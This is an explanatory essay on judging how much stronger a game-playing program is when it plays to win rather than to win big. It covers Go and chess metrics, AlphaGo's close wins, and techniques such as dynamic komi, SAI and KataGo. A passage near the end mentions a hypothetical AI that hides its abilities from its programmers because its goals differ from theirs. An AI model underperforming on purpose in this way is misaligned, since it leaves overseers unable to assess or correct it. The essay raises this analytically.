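# Measuring how much stronger an agent is when it plays to win and not to win by a lot

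## What does a win say about how much stronger the winner is?

A player's strength is their ability to get good results against opponents. In two-player games such as Go and chess, people usually estimate it from those results, so someone who often beats strong opponents gets a high rating. This works well for human players, who win and lose against one another often enough for the results to show how their strengths compare. It works less well for the strongest computer programs, which beat humans almost every time. Final scores do not solve this problem, because some of the best-known Go programs choose the moves that maximise their probability of winning, whatever the margin. Such a program can be far stronger than its opponent and still win by only half a point.

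The same difficulty arises for any AI system whose developers reward it for succeeding but not for succeeding by a lot. Go and chess offer the best evidence because both have exact rules, long records of human play and programs stronger than any person.

### How a Go game ends

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with Black moving first. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them by occupying every empty point next to them. The aim is to hold more of the board than the other side. The game ends when both players pass, and they then count their points. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points they surround. Moving first is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, fixed at 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under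 Japanese and Korean rules. The half point makes a tie impossible. If Black holds 184 of the 361 intersections and White 177, Black is 7 points ahead on the board, but with a komi of 7.5 White wins the game by half a point.

Many Go games end before the score is counted because a player who sees no way to win resigns. The record then gives the winner but no score. Programs resign too. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that resigned practice games when its evaluation fell below a set threshold. Because the most lopsided games usually end in resignation, an average of recorded margins is mostly an average over close games.

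### What a centipawn measures

Chess has no final score of this kind. A win earns one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, however large the winner's advantage was. The nearest thing to a margin is an evaluation of the position during the game. By the usual convention, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Chess engines, which are programs that play chess and evaluate positions and moves, give evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +150 used to mean an advantage of a pawn and a half.

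That meaning no longer holds for the strongest engines. The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess engine of recent years, now tie the unit to results. At an evaluation of +100, Stockfish wins half of its games against an equally strong opponent, and at 0 a draw is almost certain. The developers fitted the scale to games that Stockfish played against itself, so the unit changes as the engine improves. They refitted it in September 2026, and according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), an old evaluation of 78 became roughly 100.

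Other people convert the same number differently. A forum post on the chess server Lichess, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the server's own formula, which simplifies to

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

for an evaluation of $c$ centipawns. At +100 this gives 59%. On Stockfish's curve, as the post describes it, the same evaluation means a 50% chance of winning, almost a 50% chance of a draw and hardly any chance of losing. The two curves need not contradict each other, since the chance of converting an advantage depends on who is playing. Against a weak opponent, Stockfish's developers remark, even a negative evaluation can end in a win.

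### Four meanings of "advantage"

Someone who calls one player much stronger than another may have any of four quantities in mind.

The chance of winning is the share of games that a player would win against a given opponent. The margin is how much the player wins or loses by. The average error per move is how much worse the player's moves are, on average, than the best ones available. In Go the unit is points lost, which is the drop in the expected final score as estimated by a reference engine, an engine used to grade someone else's moves. In chess the unit is usually the centipawn. The distance from perfect play is how far a player falls short of one who never worsens the result obtainable against the best possible replies.

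The last two are easy to confuse. A Go move that turns a certain 20-point win into a certain 5-point win gives up 15 points, but it is still perfect play if "result" means winning or losing, and an error only if "result" means the score. Nobody knows what perfect play is in chess or on a full-size Go board, so any figure for the distance from it is an estimate.

Simple arithmetic connects the margin in Go with the cost of errors. Let $v$ be White's margin if neither side ever loses a point, and let $L_B$ and $L_W$ be the points that Black and White lose over the whole game. White's final margin is then

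$$M = v + L_B - L_W.$$

The margin depends only on the difference between the two players' errors. Two beginners who each lose 200 points to mistakes finish with the same margin as two masters who each lose 10.

An invented example shows how much the four quantities can differ. Anna and Ben each play ten games as White against the same opponent, making 100 moves a game. We set $v$ to half a point, so White begins with a won position.

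Anna wins nine of ten games. In each win, the opponent loses 30 points and she loses 28, mostly through safe moves once she is ahead, so she wins by 2.5. In the tenth game, the opponent loses 20 points and she loses 22, so she is beaten by 1.5. Ben wins seven of ten games. In each win, the opponent loses 30 points and he loses 10, so he wins by 20.5. In each of the other three, the opponent loses 10 points and he loses 20, so he is beaten by 9.5. Each defeat contains one mistake that turned a won position into a lost one, and the wins contain none.

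| | Anna | Ben | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Anna |
| Average margin | 2.1 points | 11.5 points | Ben |
| Average points lost per move | 0.27 | 0.13 | Ben |
| Won positions thrown away | 1 | 3 | Anna |

The four rows don't have to pair up in this way. If Anna had thrown away a won position in five of her victories and her opponent had handed it back each time, she would have made six such mistakes to Ben's three and still have won more games. If Ben had chosen complicated positions in which he and his opponent each lost an extra 30 points per game, his margins would have been the same, but his average loss would have risen to 0.43 points a move, worse than Anna's.

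Another problem with measuring the size of errors in chess is that the unit, average centipawn loss, depends on the engine that does the grading, according to slides from a University at Buffalo seminar. An engine's programmers can rescale its evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. Doubling every evaluation, for example, would leave the engine's choice of moves unchanged but double the average loss of every player it graded. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, used a unit with a plainer meaning: the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw.

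### From results to ratings

That last quantity, the expected score, is also what the Elo rating system predicts. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system for chess, and Go players and programmers have adopted it. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A in a game against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. If A is ahead by 100 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.25}$, or 0.56, and A's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or 91%. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio of A's expected score to B's by ten, so at 800 points the ratio is a hundred to one. The predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change none of them, and ratings from two groups of players who never meet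 are not comparable.

Evaluators can also use the formula to convert a score into a rating difference. A share $s$ of the points corresponds to a lead of $400 \log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$. This lead can be smaller than the result suggests. AlphaZero's 64–36 match win over Stockfish in 2017 "looks like a shellacking", as *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts it, but corresponds to a lead of only 100 points. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner took 19 of the 21 decisive games but scored 58.5% overall, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points.

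This calculation doesn't use margins. A Go player who wins 91 games in 100 by half a point gets the same rating as one who wins 91 by fifty points. A rating gap also doesn't measure the distance from perfect play. *Truth from Zero* puts the later version AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human Go players, and AlphaZero less than 700 above the best humans in chess. The gap might be smaller in chess because AlphaZero was less superior there. It might equally be smaller because the best humans were already closer to perfect play, which left less room above them, in a game where accurate play by both sides tends to end in a draw.

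### AlphaGo's record against professionals

AlphaGo is the standard example of a program that beat the best human players without showing by how much it could have beaten them. Google's DeepMind entered successive versions of it in four sets of games between 2015 and 2017.

| Opponent | Date | Result for AlphaGo | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, European champion | October 2015 | 5–0 | one win by 2.5 points, four by resignation |
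| Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | March 2016 | 4–1 | all five by resignation |
| Leading professionals, online | December 2016 to January 2017 | 60–0 | 14 wins on points, 45 by resignation, one on time |
| Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | May 2017 | 3–0 | one win by half a point, two by resignation |

The match against Fan Hui was the first in which a program beat a professional on a full-size board without handicap stones, the extra stones the weaker player has on the board before the stronger player's first move. AlphaGo won 72 of the 73 games in the table. Only 16 of the games have a score, and AlphaGo won all 16. The largest margin is 7.5 points, and ten of the 16 margins are 2.5 points or less.

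"AlphaGo" in this table refers to three versions of the program. Silver and colleagues rated the version that beat Fan Hui at 3,144, the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739, and Master, which won the sixty online games, at 4,858. Master also beat Ke Jie (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). The conditions differed too, as all but one of the online games were fast, with 20 or 30 seconds a move for most of the play. Speed can matter a good deal. In the same week that AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0, it beat him only 3–2 in five faster informal games.

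Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that AlphaGo's 3–0 victory over Ke Jie does not by itself imply that AlphaGo was the better player, since a player has a one in eight chance of beating an equal opponent three times in a row. Grace also uses AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 record against Master. If Master would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half, because under the Elo formula, multiplying odds of 11 to 89 by odds of 89 to 11 gives even odds. This assumes that a lead measured between two programs carries over to games against a human, which may not hold, though 11% is a low threshold. Master's sixty straight online wins are stronger evidence that it was better than the professionals it met, since equal players would produce such a run about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

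So it is clear which player is stronger, but the recorded scores are a poor guide to how much stronger, because AlphaGo's objective did not depend on the margin of victory. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes the original program as searching for the move most likely to lead to a win. Master was trained with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so winning by half a point counted as much as winning by fifty.

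Ke Jie lost the first game of his 2017 match against Master by half a point. A player almost as strong as Master could have lost by that score, but so could a player Master would have beaten by thirty points if DeepMind had trained Master to maximise its margin. An evaluator can tell from the game record who won, but needs another way to find out how much the winner could have won by.

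## Why does a program that maximises its chance of winning often win by little?

AlphaGo's close finishes follow from the way it learned and the way it chose its moves, since neither step took the score into account.

### From the reward to the move

A program of this kind learns from self-play, meaning games against copies or earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training software labels every position +1 if the side to move went on to win and −1 if it went on to lose. A neural network called the value network learns to predict the label. Its error is smallest, on average, when it predicts the average label for positions of that sort. If $p$ is the probability of winning, this average is

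$$v = p \cdot (+1) + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1.$$

The margin plays no part in it.

To choose a move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations, one playout at a time. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program that closely follows AlphaGo's successors. At each branching, the search takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

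$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}.$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions explored so far after move $c$, and $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through $c$. $P(c)$ comes from the policy, another output of the network, which predicts how likely each move is to be good. The second term steers the search towards promising moves that it has hardly tried, and shrinks as $N(c)$ grows. When a playout reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into $V$ for every move along the path. After hundreds or thousands of playouts, the program usually plays the move with the most playouts, which is normally the one with the best $V$. In AlphaGo, $V$ estimates only the chance of winning.

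### Twelve points for four percentage points

Suppose that such a program has two candidate moves. Move A is a quiet defensive move, after which the final margin has a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 1.5. Move B invades the opponent's territory, after which the margin has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10. If both margins follow a normal distribution, with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, the chances of finishing above zero are

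$$P_A = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{1.5}\right) = 97.7\%, \qquad P_B = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{15}{10}\right) = 93.3\%.$$

The program plays A. It gives up 12 expected points to gain 4.4 percentage points of win probability, which is the right choice for a player who only needs to win. A spectator sees a win by about 3 points and cannot tell that a margin of 15 was available.

If the program had to win by more than one point, it would switch from A to B, because A would succeed 90.9% of the time and B 91.9%. If it had to win by more than five, A would succeed 9% of the time and B 84%. Several of the repairs described below work by changing the target in this way.

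### When every move looks won, or lost

In that example the program gave up points for some safety, but a program that is far enough ahead also gives up points for nothing. With a lead of 20 points and a standard deviation of 5, its win probability is 99.997%, and a move that wastes 5 points lowers this only to 99.87%. In an even position, 5 extra points would raise the win probability from 50% to 84%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the network's estimates is enough to hide the waste when the program is far ahead, so it chooses between a good move and a wasteful one almost at random.

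Near the end of the game, even that small difference disappears. A program that leads by 6.5 points and has worked out the rest of the game exactly can give up six of them and its win probability will still be 100%. Against the best replies, a move can preserve the lead or reduce it, but not increase it. If the program chooses arbitrarily among winning moves, its lead therefore shrinks towards half a point, however large it was.

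The same thing happens to a program that is losing. Baudiš (2011) describes the problem in Monte Carlo programs that are far ahead or far behind. These programs, the generation before AlphaGo, estimated a position's value by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. When almost all of these simulated games have the same result, the difference between two moves' estimates is small compared with the noise. A strong human who is behind keeps the game as close as possible and waits for mistakes. A program whose estimates are all near 0% may instead try a trick that the opponent easily refutes, or throw away more points. Its margins can therefore understate its strength both when it loses heavily and when it wins narrowly.

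Slack moves can also cost games, but only in combination with another error. David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, argued this in a 2017 forum thread, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*. A program gives points away because it evaluates the game as won, and losing those points matters only if the evaluation is wrong. The Go program Zen had lost games like this. Another participant described Zen's game against the Korean professional Park Junghwan, in which it led by roughly the value of komi, gave up part of the lead and then misjudged whether some stones were dead. Wu concluded that programmers gained more by correcting the misjudgements than by working on the slack moves. Bill Spight, a strong amateur, thought that people were too quick to assume that these moves were optimal. By his count, AlphaGo took a move worth 1 point in its fifth game against Lee Sedol when one worth 1.25 was available.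 This didn't affect the result, but in a different position it could have.

### The half-point win over Ke Jie

The best-documented case is AlphaGo's first game against Ke Jie, on 23 May 2017, which AlphaGo won by half a point. Ke Jie finished seven points ahead on the board, but AlphaGo had White and so received a komi of 7.5. *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go* (The Christian Science Monitor) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, calling the result "the closest margin possible". Hassabis explained at the press conference that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and not the size of the margin, and that at each decision it takes "what it thinks is the most certain path to victory, with less risk" (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

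People who followed the game did not think it had been close. According to the American Go Association's report, the professional commentator Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on, and Anders Kierulf, a Go programmer, doubted that Ke Jie ever had a real chance. These comments don't measure the lead, and Hassabis, who described what AlphaGo maximises in general, did not say how many points it had given up in this game. Slack play may also mislead people about a program's skill. In the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), one player called Zen's endgame very weak, and another asked whether its habit of giving up points when ahead had misled them.

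### Dynamic komi

Programmers worked on this problem before AlphaGo. Their early solution, dynamic komi, sets the program a larger winning margin than the rules require. Baudiš and Gailly (2012) describe in *PACHI* how their Monte Carlo program Pachi used it. A search distinguishes moves best when it wins about half of its simulated games. If it is winning 90% of them, the program can start counting only those won by at least 10 points as wins. This lowers the share of wins and makes differences between moves visible again. It also introduces a slight bias, because the program is now aiming for a margin that the rules don't require.

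In even games, Pachi raised the imaginary komi against itself whenever its estimated chance of winning rose above 85%. Baudiš and Gailly write that without this adjustment, the program often steered towards a half-point win with "what humans consider silly moves". The adjustment meant Pachi could win by large margins when it had a comfortable lead. In handicap games, Pachi began with a komi based on the number of handicap stones and steadily reduced it during the game.

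The technique also made Pachi stronger if it adjusted the komi in the right way. One version changed the komi one point at a time to keep the estimated chance of winning between 45% and 50%. It won between 54% and 59% of even games against Pachi without dynamic komi, depending on the thinking time. A version that set the komi from the average score of the simulated games won only 46%. Against the older program GNU Go, neither version changed the win rate by more than the margin of error.

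Under dynamic komi, the komi that brings the estimated chance of winning back to 50% also gives an evaluator a useful estimate of how far ahead the program is.

### SAI and the whole curve

Pachi had to find that komi by trial and error during the search. SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, predicts the chance of winning at every komi at once. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, first tried the idea on a board of 7 by 7 lines, and in *SAI* (2019) they moved to 9 by 9. They built the program from Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, and replaced its single estimate of the win probability with a curve:

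$$\rho_s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\beta_s(\alpha_s + k_s + x)\big)}.$$

For the player to move in position $s$, $\alpha_s$ is the expected lead on the board in points, and $k_s$ is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. The variable $x$ is the number of extra points given to that player, so trying to win by $n$ points means setting $x = -n$. The ordinary chance of winning is $\rho_s(0)$, and the expected margin is $\alpha_s + k_s$. The parameter $\beta_s$ is large when the score is nearly settled, because a point or two then decides the game.

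A finished game gives only one result at one komi, which isn't enough to estimate two parameters. The team therefore branched some training games from mid-game positions, resetting the komi to make each position even. Without this step, they had been unable to estimate both parameters accurately on the smaller board.

The curve also shows exactly why slack moves appear. Its slope is $\beta\rho(1-\rho)$, which is greatest when the chance of winning is 50% and approaches zero near 0% and 100%. With $\beta = 0.5$ and an expected margin of 10 points, the chance of winning is 99.3%, and one more point adds about 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 12 in an even position.

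SAI can evaluate moves on the steep part of the curve instead. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how far to shift, through the condition

$$\rho_s(x_\lambda) = \lambda \cdot 0.5 + (1-\lambda)\,\rho_s(0).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes. With $\lambda = 1$ the program in our example has $x_\lambda = -10$, so it treats the game as even and competes for every point. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the right-hand side is 74.7% and $x_\lambda$ is about −7.8, so the program plays as though it had to win by nearly 8 points. A second parameter, $\mu$, which is no larger than $\lambda$, sets $x_\mu$ in the same way, and SAI averages the win probability over the range between $x_\mu$ and $x_\lambda$. If $\mu$ is 0, the range includes the real komi.

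Morandin and colleagues tested these settings with three strong SAI networks against a much weaker one. The table shows the strong networks' results as White on the 9 by 9 board, with the margin averaged over the games they won.

| What the program maximises | Games won | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability only ($\lambda = \mu = 0$) | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0$ | 96.5% | 16.6 points |
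| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0$, only when ahead | 95.5% | 23.5 points |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$, only when ahead | 90.7% | 36.2 points |
| $\lambda = \mu = 1$ | 80.8% | 31.2 points |

The first change more than doubled the margin and lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point. Competing for every point regardless of the position, as in the last row, lowered it by 16 percentage points. The same setting reduced wins much more against an equally strong opponent. When the strong networks played themselves, their wins fell from 69.2% to 43.8% as White and from 30% to 0.5% as Black.

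A similar shift can help a program that is losing. Two of the three strong networks won fewer than 5% of their games when they gave the weak one two handicap stones and received a komi of 6.5. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 raised their win rates to 12% and 22.5%, but made no noticeable difference for the third network.

The team also compared SAI with Leela Zero, which maximises only its chance of winning. Each program played 200 games as White against the weak network. Leela Zero won all 200, and SAI, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, won 194. Two strong amateurs then scored a random sample of 20 wins from each program without knowing which was which. The average margin was 6.3 points for Leela Zero and 16 for SAI. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 games and 18 of SAI's. The two programs' networks also differed, so the table above, in which only the objective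 changes, is better evidence of the objective's effect.

### KataGo's score term

KataGo keeps the real komi and adds a reward for points. For a final margin $x$ on a board $b$ lines wide, Wu defines the program's utility as

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The weight $c$ was 0.5 at the start of the main training run and 0.4 after the first two days. At the start of each search, KataGo sets $x_0$ to the margin its network predicts for the current position. The arctangent is steepest at $x_0$ and flattens out on both sides, so likely gains of a few points count for more than remote chances of a huge win. Resetting $x_0$ preserves the incentive to gain points in lopsided games. If $x_0$ stayed at zero, the next point for a program leading by 40 points on a full-size board would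 count for less than a fifth as much as in an even game.

With $c = 0.4$ on a full-size board, one point near $x_0$ adds about 0.013 to the utility, while one percentage point of win probability adds 0.02. KataGo will therefore give up about two thirds of a percentage point of win probability to gain a point. This changes the choice between moves A and B if the predicted margin is 9. A's expected utility is then 0.954 − 0.077 = 0.877 and B's is 0.866 + 0.066 = 0.932, so KataGo chooses B. KataGo would still give up three points to raise its chance of winning from 95% to 98%, because three points are worth only about two percentage points.

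KataGo is strong evidence that a program can value points without becoming weak. It won 60% to 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the training computation. It is less clear how much the score term itself contributed, because none of Wu's comparison runs removed that term alone. One run removed the parts of the network's training that predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, and its rating after about two days was 1,139 instead of 1,329. That shows the value of learning to predict the score, not of playing to increase it. The KataGo documentation now says that maximising the score leads to fewer slack endgame moves when winning and stronger play when far behind in handicap games, but it gives no figure for either benefit. KataGo also has a separate setting for handicap games.

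### How much of the hidden margin comes out

SAI played a five-game match on the 9 by 9 board against Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength. Set to maximise only its chance of winning, SAI won the first game, an even one, by 2.5 points. It then won while giving 2 extra points, and again while giving 4. When giving 6, it lost as White and won as Black. Morandin and colleagues conclude that SAI had been playing slack moves from about move 20 of the first game. Five games are few, but the later ones suggest that the first margin understated SAI's advantage by several points.

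A score-aware program's winning margin shows more of this advantage, but no single margin measures it. The same SAI networks beat the same opponent by 7.5 points or by 36, depending on how much risk their objective allowed. The margin also depends on the loser's objective. A losing program that maximises only its chance of winning has no reason to defend its remaining points, so part of a large margin may come from points the loser didn't defend rather than from the winner's skill.

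Evaluators can also use KataGo's estimate of the score during the game, before any slack moves reduce the lead. The estimate is roughly the change in komi that would make the position even. A commenter on *Table*, Nordic Go Dojo's page about the value of handicap stones, notes that the estimate becomes less reliable in very lopsided positions. An evaluator measuring a large gap needs it most in those positions. In some endgames, evaluators can check KataGo against perfect play. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2024) evaluates it on puzzles for which a solver finds the exact score and the best moves.

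KataGo could reveal more if it maximised only the score, but it would probably win less often. Wu wrote in the 2017 thread that programmers had found that maximising wins worked far better than maximising any version of the expected point difference they had tried. Morandin and colleagues add that the score is an unstable training reward because a single point can change the winner. KataGo's formula limits the influence of points for this reason. With $c = 0.4$, every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6, so a certain win by half a point is better than any loss.

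## How well can experts judge how far ahead a stronger player is?

When the final score doesn't show how far ahead the winner was, an evaluator can ask strong players who watched the game. AlphaGo's five-game match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 is a good test of this method because professionals commented on the games live without seeing AlphaGo's estimates, and stronger programs have since analysed some of the same positions.

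### How a professional judges a position

A Go player without an engine estimates the score by counting, as the American Go teacher Nate Morse explained in a 2026 interview with the game designer Frank Lantz. The player first counts the territory each side already holds, which can come to 60 points a side. Then the player judges what Morse calls the balance of power, meaning the points that each side's strong and weak groups are likely to gain or lose it later. If Black is 30 points behind on territory, the player has to judge whether Black's strength elsewhere is worth 30 points. The player usually ends up with a feeling of being a slight or a heavy favourite.

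Professionals can also check their sense of who is ahead. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2015, describes a technique called tewari in *Challenge Match* (Fan, 2016), his commentary for DeepMind on the Lee Sedol match. The player mentally removes equal numbers of black and white stones, or changes the order of the moves, and looks at how efficiently the remaining stones work together. The Chinese professional Nie Weiping applied tewari to the opening of game 5. After he removed four stones of each colour, Black's remaining stones were plainly cramped, and he concluded that White was better. AlphaGo also slightly favoured White. According to Fan, professionals agree that judgement is the hardest part of Go.

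In a close game, an error of three or four points in such an estimate is enough to name the wrong leader.

### What the commentators said in games 1 and 2

Towards the end of Lee's first game against AlphaGo, Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9 dan), told viewers of the English broadcast that the game was still "very close". Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, was watching with Demis Hassabis and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers. He recounts in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016) that Hassabis frowned and shook his head. DeepMind's technical team could see AlphaGo's evaluation, which the public could not. Lee resigned after 186 moves, three and a half hours after the start.

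Accounts of Redmond's opinion differ. One viewer recalled that Redmond expected Lee to win until Lee resigned, which is a larger error than calling the game close. Another viewer remembered that Myungwan Kim, a 9 dan professional on a different channel, was fairly sure after the fighting in the lower right corner that AlphaGo would win. Kim reportedly guessed that AlphaGo had given up about a point and a half there because it was winning anyway.

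Redmond's "very close" and Hassabis's certainty could both have been right. Suppose White leads by 2.5 points late in the game, and the change in margin over the remaining moves has a standard deviation of 1 point. White then has a 99.4% chance of winning, even though the lead is small. A commentator may call such a game close because of the margin, even when a program reports a 99% chance of winning.

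In game 2 the disagreement was about who was ahead. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that from the midway point on, AlphaGo had estimated a high chance of winning, while the professional commentators couldn't tell which player was leading. An Younggil, an 8 dan professional, wrote afterwards that control of the game had changed hands several times. Lee's account was closer to AlphaGo's estimate. He said he had never felt he was leading, though a professional who has just lost may say so partly out of courtesy.

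The experts also had trouble with individual moves. When AlphaGo played move 37 of the game on the fifth line from the edge, Redmond at first thought that someone had relayed the wrong move. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post written after game 2, the AlphaGo team later reported that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. Move 167 looked to commentators like a plain mistake that gave Lee a chance. An suggested reading such slack moves as declarations of victory.

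The same post contrasts an expert commentary, in which Lee was ahead for several stretches, with reports that AlphaGo's own evaluation showed it steadily ahead. Its author asked who, apart from AlphaGo, could check the commentators. The estimate of the gap between the players depended on which account was right. If Lee really led at times, he was good enough to get ahead but not to stay there, whereas if AlphaGo led throughout, it might be close to perfect.

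### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, thought the lead had probably never changed hands. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), written after game 2 and posted while AlphaGo was winning game 3, he suggested that Lee was "far outclassed" and that nobody watching could see it.

Human players try to build a visible lead in territory because for them a lead and a win usually go together. AlphaGo maximised only its chance of winning, so it didn't need a visible lead. In Yudkowsky's account, Lee kept making slightly imperfect moves that preserved his apparent territory but lowered his chance of winning, and professionals who looked at the territory called the game even. When they later thought the game had turned in AlphaGo's favour, they may only have been noticing an advantage that had been growing since the opening.

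Therefore, even-looking games set no upper limit on estimates of AlphaGo's strength. Yudkowsky wrote that, for all anyone could tell from the games so far, AlphaGo might have won even if Lee had received a one-stone handicap, though he was not predicting that it would. In Go, a one-stone handicap usually means that the weaker player takes Black and moves first without giving White komi, which is worth about seven points.

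A game could look even in this way for two reasons. The commentators may have misjudged a position in which AlphaGo was well ahead on points. Or AlphaGo may have given up most of its points lead to make its win safer, in which case the commentators were right about the margin and wrong only about how certain the result was. Yudkowsky's essay includes both explanations. The difference matters to an evaluator because a better judge could correct the misjudgement but still couldn't see a lead in the final position if AlphaGo had already given it up.

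Yudkowsky also concluded that if an expert prefers move X and AlphaGo plays Y, the expert should assume that X was worse, or Y better, than it looked. A spectator who claims to have found an error is like someone who claims to spot a profitable pattern in share prices by eye. On this view, expert criticism of a much stronger player's moves reveals almost nothing about that player's weaknesses.

Yudkowsky did not think that AlphaGo was hiding its strength on purpose. DeepMind had trained it against copies of itself, so it probably had no model of human players and chose its moves as though its opponent were another AlphaGo. Its close games were a by-product of its objective and the structure of Go. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an AI that notices that its goals differ from its programmers' goals and so has a reason to deceive them about its abilities. The two cases can look the same to observers,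 who in both learn how far behind they are only at the end. The experiments with SAI showed that a by-product of the objective goes away when developers change the objective, but a system that hides its ability on purpose may keep hiding it after such a change.

After game 1, DeepMind's Silver said that, judging from the statistics in the technical room, Lee had "pushed AlphaGo to its limits". Silver may have been speaking graciously, but his remark does not fit the view that Lee never had a chance.

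### Game 4 and the correction

Lee won game 4. AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, and by move 77 commentators had begun to think that Lee was lost. Lee then played move 78, a wedge in the centre of the board that commentators called brilliant. Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. GBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes him as saying that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo then played a series of very poor moves and resigned.

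Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that this defeat had "at least partially invalidated" it. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" rather than just slightly better than Lee. Most of its moves that looked stupid were too clever for human observers, but a few really were stupid. The rule about apparent mistakes therefore fails for AlphaGo, because an expert who dismisses every apparent mistake will also dismiss the real ones. Yudkowsky kept the rule for chess, where engines had been well beyond human players for years. He also suggested that programs may remain stronger than people but still beatable for longer than he had thought.

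The note also suggests that the games may have been close because of a quirk of AlphaGo's Monte Carlo search, not because AlphaGo played with an efficiency beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky expected an answer within a few years, once several programs without such flaws could analyse the games.

SAI's winning margins more than doubled when its objective changed but its kind of search did not, which is evidence that a quirk of the search alone does not explain close wins. AlphaGo's collapse in game 4 has a different explanation from its close wins. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, described moves 87 to 101 as typical errors of Monte Carlo programs, which play badly when every move seems to lose. A program can have this weakness and still be far ahead in the games it wins.

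### What later programs found in the first four games

Later analysis of game 1 supports Yudkowsky. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, from the teaching website Go Magic, reports that modern programs rate White, AlphaGo's colour, as comfortable from very early on, with a small advantage that widened steadily after the first fight. Ormerod's 2016 commentary said instead that AlphaGo started well, and that Lee began to come back with move 81, played questionable moves at 119 and 123, and lost the game with move 129. If the programs are right, Lee's comeback and the late turning point were largely illusions. However, Go Magic gives no move-by-move evaluations, and a comfortable position would not necessarily survive a handicap.

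*AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from AI Sensei, a website that reviews games with KataGo, reports that KataGo would also have played move 37, after one other exchange. Redmond therefore misjudged the move at first. The analysis doesn't show who was leading at any point in the game. The best evidence for that is still Hassabis's remark about the midway point.

Game 3 doesn't fit the argument well, because the experts did see that Lee was losing. An thought that Lee's move 31 might already have lost the game, and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association thought that it was decided by move 35. Lee didn't resign until move 176. An and Ormerod concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player. Lee had attacked early and fiercely in this game, and when the attack gained him too little, everyone could see that he was behind. How well experts can judge a lead seems to depend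 on the kind of position that produced it.

Computer analysis adds the most about game 4. Go Magic estimates that AlphaGo, playing Black, led by roughly ten points before move 78 and was still winning comfortably after it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo, too, would have kept a comfortable lead from there. Ten points is more than the seven that a one-stone handicap is worth, so Yudkowsky's guess about the handicap is plausible for this game up to move 77, though Lee would have played differently if he had started with seven extra points.

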